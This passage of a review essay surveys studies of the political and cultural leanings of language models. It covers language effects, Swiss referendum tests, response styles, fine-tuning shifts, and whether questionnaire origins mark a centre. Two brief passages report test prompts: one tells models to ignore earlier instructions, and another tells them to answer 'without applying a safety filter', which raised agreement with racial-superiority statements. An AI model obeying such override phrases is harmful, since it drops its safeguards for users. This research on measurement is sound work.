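Under the standard tone, all ten models with a position on the map fell on the self-expression side, at values from 0.88 to 6.05. Their average was only 0.39 units from the average for GPT models in a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues. But five of the ten are between 3.00 and 3.66 on this axis, and a change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, so the order of those five is very uncertain. The tone effect is better evidence of instability than the ratio, because it compares positions that already average ten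 prompts. The effect also varied greatly between models, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

"Western" describes the individual models only loosely. On the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, they range from −1.72 to 3.96, and two of the Qwen models score so high that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark them at the edge of their map. The replicated finding is that models lean toward self-expression and that their average is near the earlier one, which doesn't mean every model sits among the Western countries.

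### Evidence that language matters little

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about language. They asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. On the overall left–right measure, they found no significant differences between English and any other language, but many between models. The main exception by topic was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

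They also fine-tuned two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, once to favour left-wing answers and once to favour right-wing ones. The models' answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages, with few differences between languages. This is good evidence that a model's answers in different languages depend largely on something the languages share, at least when they are related and well represented in its training data.

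The selection of models explains part of the disagreement with Levy Yeyati and colleagues. Weeber and colleagues began with 15 models but analysed only the six that passed at least half of their tests of consistency under rewording. This is sensible for finding stable opinions, but it also removes the models whose rankings are most likely to change. They then averaged over many wordings and 30 replies to each, which reduces the error from relying on a single wording.

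An average over models can also hide shifts in opposite directions. In the three-language study, the average economic score shifted by only 0.2 points from English to French, because GPT-3.5 moved far to the right while most of the other models moved left. This can't be the whole explanation, since Weeber and colleagues also compared languages within each model and rarely found a significant difference.

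Both studies tested GPT-3.5, so the contrast between their results is hard to dismiss. The model's score on the economic axis of the Political Compass moved nearly five points between languages, yet Weeber and colleagues found significant language differences for it only on particular issues. The studies differ in their statements, answer options, number of wordings and scoring, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results. Together, the results rule out a general rule that changing the language always disrupts comparisons or never does.

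The subject of the question also matters. Alali and colleagues asked models about seven disputes between countries that speak different languages, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, using both languages for each dispute. The models reversed their stance in 36.7 percent of cases. A statement about the minimum wage is less likely to have two national versions in the training data.

Some studies of wording also support relative claims. Barmettler cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) in which model identity explained over 90 percent of the variance in scores and phrasing explained less than 2 percent. Even if all the remaining variance were model-specific error, a ranking of those models would have a reliability of about 0.9. That is a strong result for the whole group, but it doesn't establish whether neighbouring models in the ranking can be told apart.

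### Newer models on two Swiss ballots

By 2026, the models in the three-language study were no longer the most capable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested some released that year, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The models were asked to complete the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote, which 184 members of the National Council had also answered, and to vote on 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026. In the main referendum test, they were given the summary from the official voter booklet and asked for a yes or no.

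On Smartvote, 66 models clustered to the left of the parliament's average, and four of the six main parties had a wider internal spread than the models did. Eight leading models answered both the Smartvote and the referendum questions. Their left–right positions on Smartvote correlated only weakly (−0.25) with how much more often they voted with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the right-wing Swiss People's Party in the referendums. If the ranking had carried over, models further left on Smartvote would have consistently sided more with the Social Democrats.

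Eight models are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated. With a correlation of this size, the rankings could still be moderately related, positively or negatively. The clustering also makes a weak correlation more likely, because small differences between models on one test give little basis for predicting their scores on the other. The weak correlation is still a reason for caution about ranking current models from a single questionnaire.

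In this study, the models' broad political placement changed as well as their order. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote but with centrist and centre-right parties in the referendums. Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but hesitate over concrete bills. A habit of voting no could produce a similar shift, because left-wing parties recommend change more often. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other models showed no such general tendency, so the habit explains Grok's and Mistral's votes better than it explains the overall shift.

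Language affected the newer models unevenly. Across the four national languages, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer on 98 percent of the referendums and Claude on 94 percent, compared with 58 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 50 percent for Mistral. Llama voted yes far more often than Mistral in German (65 to 17 percent), but less often in Romansh (58 to 82 percent). This reversal depends on excluding refusals. Mistral declined to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions, and counting those as no would lower its yes share to about 48 percent, again below Llama's.

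Even the order of the answer options affects recent models by different amounts. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), swapping the options changed about 31 percent of Qwen3-32B's choices and 17 to 22 percent of Gemma 4 12B's. Such unequal sensitivity can reverse a ranking, although these figures alone don't show that it did.

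### What the differences between models consist of

A ranking that stays the same under every change of prompt may still reflect something other than the models' politics. Plisiecki and colleagues looked for what differences between models have in common by giving 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects from anxiety and empathy to values and right-wing authoritarianism. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores.

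A single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between models, and the next for 12 percent. Thirty-two questionnaires correlated with the first component, positively or negatively, at a strength above 0.5. A model's results on apparently unrelated questionnaires therefore largely reflect one common way of answering.

To help identify what the component measured, three psychology students rated 289 of the items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. Models at one end of the component more readily endorsed items about an inner life, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". They also endorsed socially desirable items less readily, and this association was stronger. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how closely items followed the component.

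Two models from the same developer can score far apart on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, a gap of almost two-thirds of the range across the 50 models. Someone comparing the two on an empathy questionnaire might report a difference in empathy when one model was just less likely to describe itself as having feelings.

Political statements seldom ask about feelings, so this explanation may apply to them less. Social desirability is more likely to distort the answers, because a model trained to give acceptable answers may agree with statements that sound tolerant. The 47.1 percent also refers to summary scores for whole questionnaires, most of which aren't political, so it doesn't show that half of the political difference between models is a response style. Because of the finding, though, researchers have to test for a response style before they interpret a ranking.

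In the same data, averaging over items can make results much more consistent. When Plisiecki and colleagues presented three items twice with identical prompts, the models gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55. For the average of 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the correlation was 0.915. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of the instruction, though. One score was based on the items where models differed most when no role was assigned. It ranked the models rather differently when they were told to answer as language models, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

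### A design that could settle the question

A decisive study would test the same current models on every combination of several languages, translations, wordings and questionnaires, and repeat each combination several times. Each questionnaire would balance left-wing and right-wing statements. Because every model would be tested under every condition, the researchers could calculate how much of the variation comes from the models, from shared error and from each kind of model-specific error. They should also report these figures without the most extreme models, which can inflate the reliability of a ranking.

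*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) describes a crossed design of this kind for answers about brands. It warns that if software scores the replies, a difference between languages can come from the scoring as well as the replies. This applies equally to answers about politics, so a study that included free-text answers would need people to check the scores in each language.

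Messing points out that averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeated runs reduces the errors they introduce, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, stays the same until researchers try another. Researchers should also report results for each language before averaging them, because a French speaker learns little from a model's average position across five languages.

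Researchers can use the existing data to estimate how many languages such a study would need. Among the four models with similar social scores in the three-language study, the model-specific error had a variance of about 0.20. Researchers would therefore have to average over about seven languages for a gap of half a point to exceed twice its standard error, and about 39 for a gap of 0.2 points, which is the whole range of those four models' averages. For many pairs of current models, "no detectable difference" may be the most precise ranking that is practical to produce.

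## Whether a shift after training shows changed values or changed ways of answering

Training can change how a model answers as well as what it favours. If a model learns to decline questions about abortion, its score on a political test may move even though it has learned nothing new about abortion. Comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself looks safer than comparing models from different companies, because errors that come from the copies' shared design and training should cancel. But this comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of change, so a claim that training moved a model's values in a particular direction needs evidence that does.

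### Shifts after film reviews and mathematics

Political scores can move even when the training has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, showed this with four small models that already followed instructions. For each of four tasks, they chose one neutral dataset and one political one:

| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
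|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | American voters discussing politics with chatbots |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarization | Scientific papers | Political news |

They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each dataset, using a method that changes few of the model's parameters. The copies and the four starting models then took the Political Compass Test under ten wordings and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. This produced 2,693 complete tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model's score shifted significantly from its starting point:

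| Model | Social, neutral text | Social, political text | Economic, neutral text | Economic, political text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 100% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In total, neutral text produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 cases and political text in 24. (The detailed results for Falcon show two significant social shifts after political text instead of three, which would make the political total 23.) Kamal and colleagues conclude that scores shift whatever the training text is about, and they found much the same on a second questionnaire, the 8 Values test. They argue that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the tests may not measure in models what they measure in people. The result is a serious problem for any claim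 that a model's score shifted because the text it was fine-tuned on was political.

However, a count of significant shifts ignores their direction and size. Gemma's social score moved 0.35 points after the film reviews and 2.00 points the other way after the news articles, and each counts as one significant shift. The appendix also compares the neutral and political copies directly. With Mistral's question-answering pair excluded, their social scores differed significantly in 13 of 15 pairs, by about 1.3 points on average, so the choice of text affected the models' final scores.

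The size of the shifts doesn't support the political explanation, though. Over the same 15 pairs, the average economic shift was 1.26 points after neutral text and 1.24 after political text. The average social shift was 0.83 points after neutral text and 1.01 after political text. Mistral's economic score moved in the same direction after training on each of these six datasets, and it moved furthest, by 4.28 points, after the scientific papers. These shifts look like a general effect of fine-tuning that depends little on the subject of the text.

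The experiment also couldn't test a prediction about which way a model would move, because the news articles came from the left, the right and the centre. It therefore can't show whether left-wing text moves a model left.

Its significance tests are probably also too generous. The settings for picking words hardly affected most scores, so the eight tests under each wording are nearly duplicates, but the analysis counts them as separate evidence. Kamal and colleagues also used one training run per dataset. They checked whether repeated runs gave similar summary quality, but not whether they gave similar political scores. For Gemma and Mistral, the size of the shift also depended on the question's wording.

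### Stances in written answers

Multiple-choice tests are especially sensitive to changes in how a model answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead followed what models wrote as training went on. They started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At each saved stage, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Its labels matched human judgment on 92 percent of 100 sampled answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label about 93 percent of the time.

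Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama gave a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Most of that rise came in the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

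Preference optimization on two standard datasets changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, and describe the changes as minimal. That description is fair for most of their figures, such as the 0.02 rise in support for immigration under DPO, but less accurate for SimPO, which raised support for climate action by 0.27. Neutrality also fell by 0.05 to 0.24 under all three methods on each of the three topics they tabulate.

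They attribute the small effect to the preference data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same stance and differed in things like length and tone. Preference optimization could therefore teach the model a style while doing little to change its stances.

### Whether neutrality is a value

The Alpaca result rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning would have made Llama more neutral, but it doesn't settle whether the 0.38 rise reflects a new value or a new response style. GPT-4o labeled an answer "neutral" if it discussed both sides or avoided taking a stance. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and classed 62 percent as refusals and 38 percent as balanced. If Llama's new neutral answers divided the same way, refusals would account for about 0.24 of the rise and balanced discussion for 0.14. This is only a rough guide,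 because the check covered the training data and not Llama's own answers.

The base models' answers, which are the starting point for the comparison, are also hard to interpret. The researchers added the word "Response:" to each question so that the base models would answer it, but a base model may still produce off-topic text. A judge could reasonably label that text neutral, even though it has little in common with a polite refusal.

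Declining to take sides is different from changing one's opinion about immigration, though it is arguably a value in itself, impartiality, which users notice and developers may well intend. Suppose that before training a model supports immigration in 40 percent of its answers, opposes it in 20 percent and is neutral in 40 percent. If neutrality rises to 78 percent and the other answers shrink in proportion, about 15 percent support immigration and 7 percent oppose it. Support minus opposition has fallen from 20 points to 7, which looks like a move to the right, even though support is still twice as common as opposition among answers that take a side.

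Bhatia and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates these changes. They had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One copy of Llama learned to prefer the supporting answers and another learned to prefer the opposing ones. These are the changes in its stance on immigration after DPO:

| Preferred answers | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
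| Supporting | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Opposing | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |

Both copies became much less neutral, and their neutrality differed by only 0.11, so the shift toward taking sides came from something the two training runs had in common. Which side each copy took depended on which answers the researchers had marked as better. Support minus opposition rose by 0.55 in one copy and fell by 0.52 in the other.

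With the same data, PPO barely changed the stance on immigration. PPO's training objective penalizes moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model, and the shifts grew when the researchers weakened that penalty. The finding that preference optimization leaves values unchanged therefore applies to common datasets and settings, and developers who use other data could get a different result.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

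If training data moves a model's positions, more left-wing data should move it further left. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this by varying the mixture of opinions in the training data. They selected OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, fell on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each for training. The share of examples in which the Democrats' answer was treated as correct ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same across mixtures.

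They trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the others. In the main comparison, the earlier stages used an even mixture and only the last stage varied.

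The agreement score counts how often the model gives each group's most common answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often. The amplification score shows whether the model has become more one-sided than its training data. When group 1's answers make up more than half of the examples,

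amplification = agreement − group 1's share of the examples

and when they make up less than half, the subtraction goes the other way round. Say that 70 percent of the examples have the Democrats' answer. On 100 test questions, a model gives the Democrats' answer 84 times, the Republicans' 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement is 84 ÷ 98, or 0.86, and its amplification is 0.16.

On questions about content covered in training, all three models became more one-sided than their training data, with amplification averaging about 0.12 on the political questions. On new questions, agreement also moved in the direction of the mixture, but less far and mostly between mixtures of 30 and 70 percent. Training that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least, and having the model reason before it answered brought agreement close to the mixture.

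Liu and colleagues chose not to score the base models because those models picked the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, regardless of its content. Their agreement scores would have depended almost entirely on whose answer came first. A shift in scores after training would then have looked like a change in values when the model had mainly learned to read the options. Comparing the eleven mixtures avoids this problem because every copy learned the answer format from the same questions.

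This is strong evidence that the training data can determine the direction of a shift, but weaker evidence of a change in values, because Liu and colleagues trained the models on survey answers and tested them on survey questions. A model could learn how Democrats complete Pew surveys without changing the advice it gives. Results on three tests of social bias, including one on decisions about individuals, didn't consistently follow the changes in agreement.

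Two models with similar scores can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. In one experiment, models received a prompt to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages that finished on the Democratic side, those that were neutral after the first stage switched 39 percent of the relevant answers. Those that had a clear preference by then, even a Republican one, switched only 2 to 14 percent.

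In their last experiment, they had pairs of models with opposite political leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned the same way as the models that wrote their training answers, for every dataset and every method used to train the original models. Mathematics solutions written by a language model may therefore carry some of its political leaning, which might explain some of the shifts that Kamal and colleagues found after training on seemingly neutral text.

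### Left, right and balanced economics

The mixture experiment trained models directly on political opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether training on one subject changes a model's position on others. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and tested the copies on subjects such as criminal justice, health and the environment. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

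Across ten subjects, the right-trained copy moved about 0.2 to the right of the original and the left-trained copy about 0.2 to the left. Both also shifted on everyday matters such as holidays and food. They barely moved on unrelated control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so the judge wasn't marking every reply from a fine-tuned model differently.

Shifts in the same direction also appeared in two tests that didn't use a judge. When the models had to pick between a left-wing and a right-wing option, the left-trained copy chose the left-wing one 84 percent of the time, the balanced copy 60 percent and the right-trained copy 23 percent. On OpinionQA, similarity to Democrats minus similarity to Republicans was 0.072 for the left-trained copy, 0.047 for the original model and 0.008 for the right-trained copy.

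Some of the changes are hard to explain as just a new way of filling in questionnaires. When the models were asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the judge classed 28 percent of the right-trained copy's answers as extreme, and none of the answers from the original or the balanced copy.

### Subtracting one trained copy from another

The balanced copy also moved to the right of the original GPT-4.1 on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with the model's starting position. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had trained only the right-leaning copy would have attributed its whole shift to right-wing content, although balanced answers to the same questions produced part of it.

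Subtracting one copy's change from another's removes the generic effect of training if it is the same in both, just as comparing two models removes their shared error. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. On criminal justice, the right-trained copy changed by −0.32, the left-trained copy by +0.20 and the balanced copy by −0.11. The difference between the two political copies is

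(−0.32) − (+0.20) = −0.52

The original model's score plays no part in this result, since both changes start from it. The balanced copy then allows an estimate of how much each side contributed:

| Compared with | Right-trained | Left-trained | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.52 |
| Balanced copy | −0.21 | +0.31 | −0.52 |

The right-leaning answers had the larger effect when measured from the original model, but the left-leaning answers did when measured from the balanced copy. The OpinionQA results change in the same way. The gap between the two political copies is the safest figure to report because it is the only one that is the same from either starting point. Its uncertainty is small enough to leave no doubt about the direction on these questions, although each copy was trained only once.

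A before-and-after comparison was even more misleading when the researchers repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The right-trained copy moved 0.039 to the right, but by this measure there is no evidence that the right-wing content caused the shift, because the balanced copy moved 0.060 to the right and a copy trained on accurate answers about food safety moved 0.032. The left-trained copy still finished 0.126 to the left of the right-trained one. When Gemma had to choose between two options, the right-trained copy finished well to the right of the balanced copy, so the result also depends on the scoring method.

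### The part that tone plays

Opposite training removes a change in style only if both sets of answers share that style, and it doesn't show what caused the generic effect. Graham and colleagues also rewrote all three sets of economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot, keeping the content. The balanced copy's average shift to the right then fell from 0.053 to 0.015, and on OpinionQA it almost disappeared. Academic tone therefore explains most of that shift better than the economics does.

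The rewriting also reduced the average gap between the left- and right-trained copies on the judged replies, from 0.40 to 0.29. The gap hardly changed on the forced choices (from 0.61 to 0.56) and grew slightly on OpinionQA (from 0.064 to 0.075). Some of the original difference in the judged replies may have been in tone, but most of it remained after the rewriting, and the multiple-choice results suggest that the positions themselves changed.

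A related experiment on food safety shows how strongly tone can affect a judge's score. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from scientific (0) to credulous (1), the model's score rose by 0.49 on health questions and by 0.27 on unrelated questions about hobbies. A study without the hobby questions could have reported the whole 0.49 as a change in beliefs about health.

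Control questions can't detect every change in style, though. A model that becomes more cautious about politics will answer questions about criminal justice more cautiously, but may answer questions about jigsaw puzzles as it did before. The balanced copy behaved rather like this on the original academic answers. A study needs both controls because they detect different problems.

A prompt can also move a score without any training. When Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning economics answers in the prompt, the original GPT-4.1 moved 0.22 to the right on new economics questions, compared with 0.23 after training. But on criminal justice, the same prompt moved it 0.11 to the left, while training had moved it about 0.3 to the right. A shift on the subject of the training is therefore poor evidence of a lasting change, since a few examples in the prompt can produce a similar shift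 temporarily. Shifts on distant subjects are more informative, but not always, because five left-leaning examples moved the criminal justice score as far as left-leaning training did.

Developers rarely train a model on only one narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the left-trained copy kept about half of its average shift and the right-trained copy kept about a tenth. These experiments show that training on political content can change a model's positions, but not how much it does so in a commercial training run.

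### Comparing a base model with a chat model

Many claims about which way training shifted a model's values compare a base model with the chat model that came after it, as people often do with the OpenAI models in OpinionQA. Without a copy trained in the opposite direction, whose results could be subtracted, at least three changes in the way of answering remain mixed with any change in values.

Refusals can change a model's score even if its opinions stay the same. For example, a base model might answer 60 of 100 questions in a left-wing way and 40 in a right-wing way. After training, it might refuse 20 of the first group and 30 of the second, and answer the other 50 as before. Researchers usually drop refusals from the score, so its left-wing share would rise from 60 to 80 percent. They can check for this by comparing the two versions of the model only on questions that both answered, although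 those questions may not be typical of the rest.

Learning the answer format has a similar effect. A base model that picks options by their position may score near the middle if the researcher shuffles them. Once it learns to respond to their content, its score can move away from the middle. The model may already have picked up that leaning from its original training text, so the shift doesn't show that later training created it. A short round of training on the answer format, with no political content, would give a fairer starting point.

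Answering neutrally usually moves a model's score towards the middle, as in the immigration example. GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on new economics questions before training and exactly 0.50, the midpoint, after training on balanced answers. On tests with no neutral option, a model with the same habit may instead refuse to answer or choose arbitrarily.

Despite these problems, comparing base and chat models can establish that users of the chat model will receive different answers, which may be all that a school or newspaper needs to know. The problems cast doubt on explanations for the difference, especially any claim that human feedback gave the model liberal values.

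### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the two explanations by combining the controls that these studies used separately. They would start from one model that already answers in the required format, then train copies of it on left-wing, right-wing, balanced and unrelated text. The answers in these texts should match in length and tone, and people should write at least some of the unrelated text, in case model-written text has a political leaning. Each kind of training needs several runs, because differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the content.

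The test should include subjects absent from the training, statements in reversed form and ordinary requests for help. Judges should separately record refusals, balanced answers and answers that take a side. If the training changed the model's values, the left- and right-trained copies should move apart on new subjects, and the gap should remain when statements are reversed, when the tone changes and when only answers that take a side are counted. If the training changed only the way of answering, the copies should mostly move together, or the gap should disappear in one of these checks.

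The same approach would work on a real chatbot. A developer could take the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning and train three versions from it: one on the actual preference data, one on the same data without the politically contested pairs, and one on the data with the preferences in those pairs reversed. The difference between the first two versions would show what people's political judgments added to the model. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have the saved copy or the preference data.

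## Whether the scales have a meaningful centre

Calling a model "left of centre" or "neutral" requires a meaningful centre, though comparing two models doesn't. The zero of the Political Compass isn't the average opinion of any known public. If the public's average were −4, models at −3 and −1 would both be to the right of it.

### Eight models on the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues examined what a score near zero means. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. Their 300 configurations covered 14 languages and varied the introduction, the instruction, the answer labels and the order of the options. They repeated the tests at three levels of quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. They applied their reconstructed scoring rule to the models' answer probabilities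 rather than to sampled replies.

The larger models mostly scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an average economic score of −2.73. Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift them as much as French or German did. The wording of the instruction, the answer labels and the option order also had noticeable effects. Quantization had the least effect.

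The scores also depended on how the models answered. When Qwen models reasoned and wrote a reply before choosing an option, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities directly. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two methods, so these figures are rough.

A shift of 0.8 points wouldn't bring Gemma 3 12B to the centre. The smallest models were already close to it, but their scores were a poor measure of their politics.

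### How to score zero without being moderate

On every statement that affects the score, two of the four options move it one way and two move it the other way. Random answers therefore cancel out on average, and the expected score is (0, 0). But the score from a single random questionnaire varies, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, based on the variances that Debevc and colleagues report. Random answers could therefore easily produce a score of −2 on economics in one run.

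A model that always picks the same letter or position also averages to the origin if the researcher reverses the options and letters in every combination. Here is what three fixed habits produce when the standard list runs from A, "strongly disagree", to D, "strongly agree":

| Arrangement | Always picks "A" | Always picks the first option | Always agrees strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
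| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Average position | Origin | Origin | Authoritarian |

The first two habits give each extreme answer half the time, so their effects cancel. The third depends on the label's meaning, so rearranging the list doesn't affect it.

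The size of that third effect follows from the questionnaire. Agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements and in the other on 12. An extreme answer moves the social score by half of a statement's average range of 0.47 points, or about 0.235. Agreeing strongly with everything therefore gives roughly

(31 − 12) × 0.235 ≈ 4.5 points

toward the authoritarian end. The economic statements split evenly, nine and nine, so they contribute almost nothing. A model that never considered a single statement would look like an economically moderate authoritarian.

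Debevc and colleagues give a similar figure, 4.36, but attribute the authoritarian score to always answering "strongly disagree". That conflicts with the weights that Motoki and colleagues published, under which always disagreeing gives a libertarian score, so the sign is probably wrong. Another result from Debevc and colleagues also suggests that agreeing raises the authoritarian score. When they told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", the models agreed more with statements such as one asserting racial superiority. The models' social scores moved 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction across all twelve set-ups.

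### Moderate answers or no direction at all

To find out why some models scored near zero, Debevc and colleagues counted how often each model's most probable answer to the individual statements leaned left or libertarian. Chance is 50 percent on both axes, because they averaged the two kinds of social statement separately. They also counted how often the model chose one of the two "strongly" options.

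| Model | Left-wing economic answers | Libertarian social answers | "Strongly" options on economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 67% |

Gemma 3 1B chose extreme answers more often than any other model, but those answers favoured no particular side. It scored near the origin because its answers did not depend on what the statements said, so it would be wrong to call it centrist.

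This also affects claims about model size. In both families, the lean becomes more consistent as the models grow. This could mean that larger models are more ideological, but Debevc and colleagues point out that they may just be better at answering the questions. Gemma 3 12B moved to −7.42 on economics when it played a Marxist and to +6.94 when it played a supporter of laissez-faire, so it clearly used the content of the statements. A smaller model that can't do this has no measurable lean to compare with a larger model's.

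### Where a centrist would score

The researchers also told the models to answer as centrists. Gemma 3 27B then chose far fewer extreme options (21 percent instead of 61 percent on economics), but the direction of its answers changed little. It still gave left-wing answers to 64 percent of the economic statements and libertarian answers to 71 percent of the social ones.

This may be because the model is mistaken about what centrists believe, or because real centrists would score some distance from the questionnaire's origin. Answers from self-described centrists would help to decide between the two explanations.

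Debevc and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the origin is a political centre. First, as far as they know, nobody has substantially revised the statements or their weights since 2001, while some of the disputes behind them have faded or been settled by consensus and newer ones are missing. Second, the political mainstream differs between countries. They conclude that coordinates are best understood as relative positions within a "static, historical framework". Researchers can then use scores to tell whether one model answers further to the left than another on these statements, but not how either compares with the public today.

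### Models that resemble whoever answers evenly

Comparing models with real people, instead of with the questionnaire's origin, can go wrong in a similar way. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions covered topics such as sex, income, health insurance and employment. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and the newest included GPT-4 and Llama 3.

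All the models favoured the answer labelled "A" to some degree. After the researchers corrected for this by averaging over many orders of the options, the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the answers, whatever the question and however large the model. Americans' answers depend on the question. They divide almost equally when asked their sex, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

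A model that answers evenly will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent on two questions, and that two groups answer as follows:

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 55% | 80% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Question 2 | 80% | 55% | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The similarity is 1 minus the difference between the two shares, which is what the OpinionQA formula gives for a question with two answers. A survey of questions like the first would show that the model represents group A, and a survey of questions like the second would show that it represents group B. The model is the same in both surveys and has no preference in either, so which group it is closer to depends here on how the groups divide on the chosen questions.

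Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, including the one behind OpinionQA. The ideological, income and religious groups that Santurkar and colleagues found closest to the base models, such as moderates, are the ones whose answers are most evenly spread.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that feedback-trained models' apparent shift toward liberals could also be an artefact of answering biases. That explanation is less convincing for text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on single answers and stayed closer to liberals when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options.

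Instruction training made the evenness of the models' answers vary from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than the population's. The answers didn't generally move closer to the census figures, except in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

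### The same problem with national averages

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models that were all trained to follow instructions. The study asked ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer Hofstede's values questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. It used prompts in 20 languages and compared the results with the countries' published scores. The models' answers stayed close to the middle of nearly every dimension, whatever the country.

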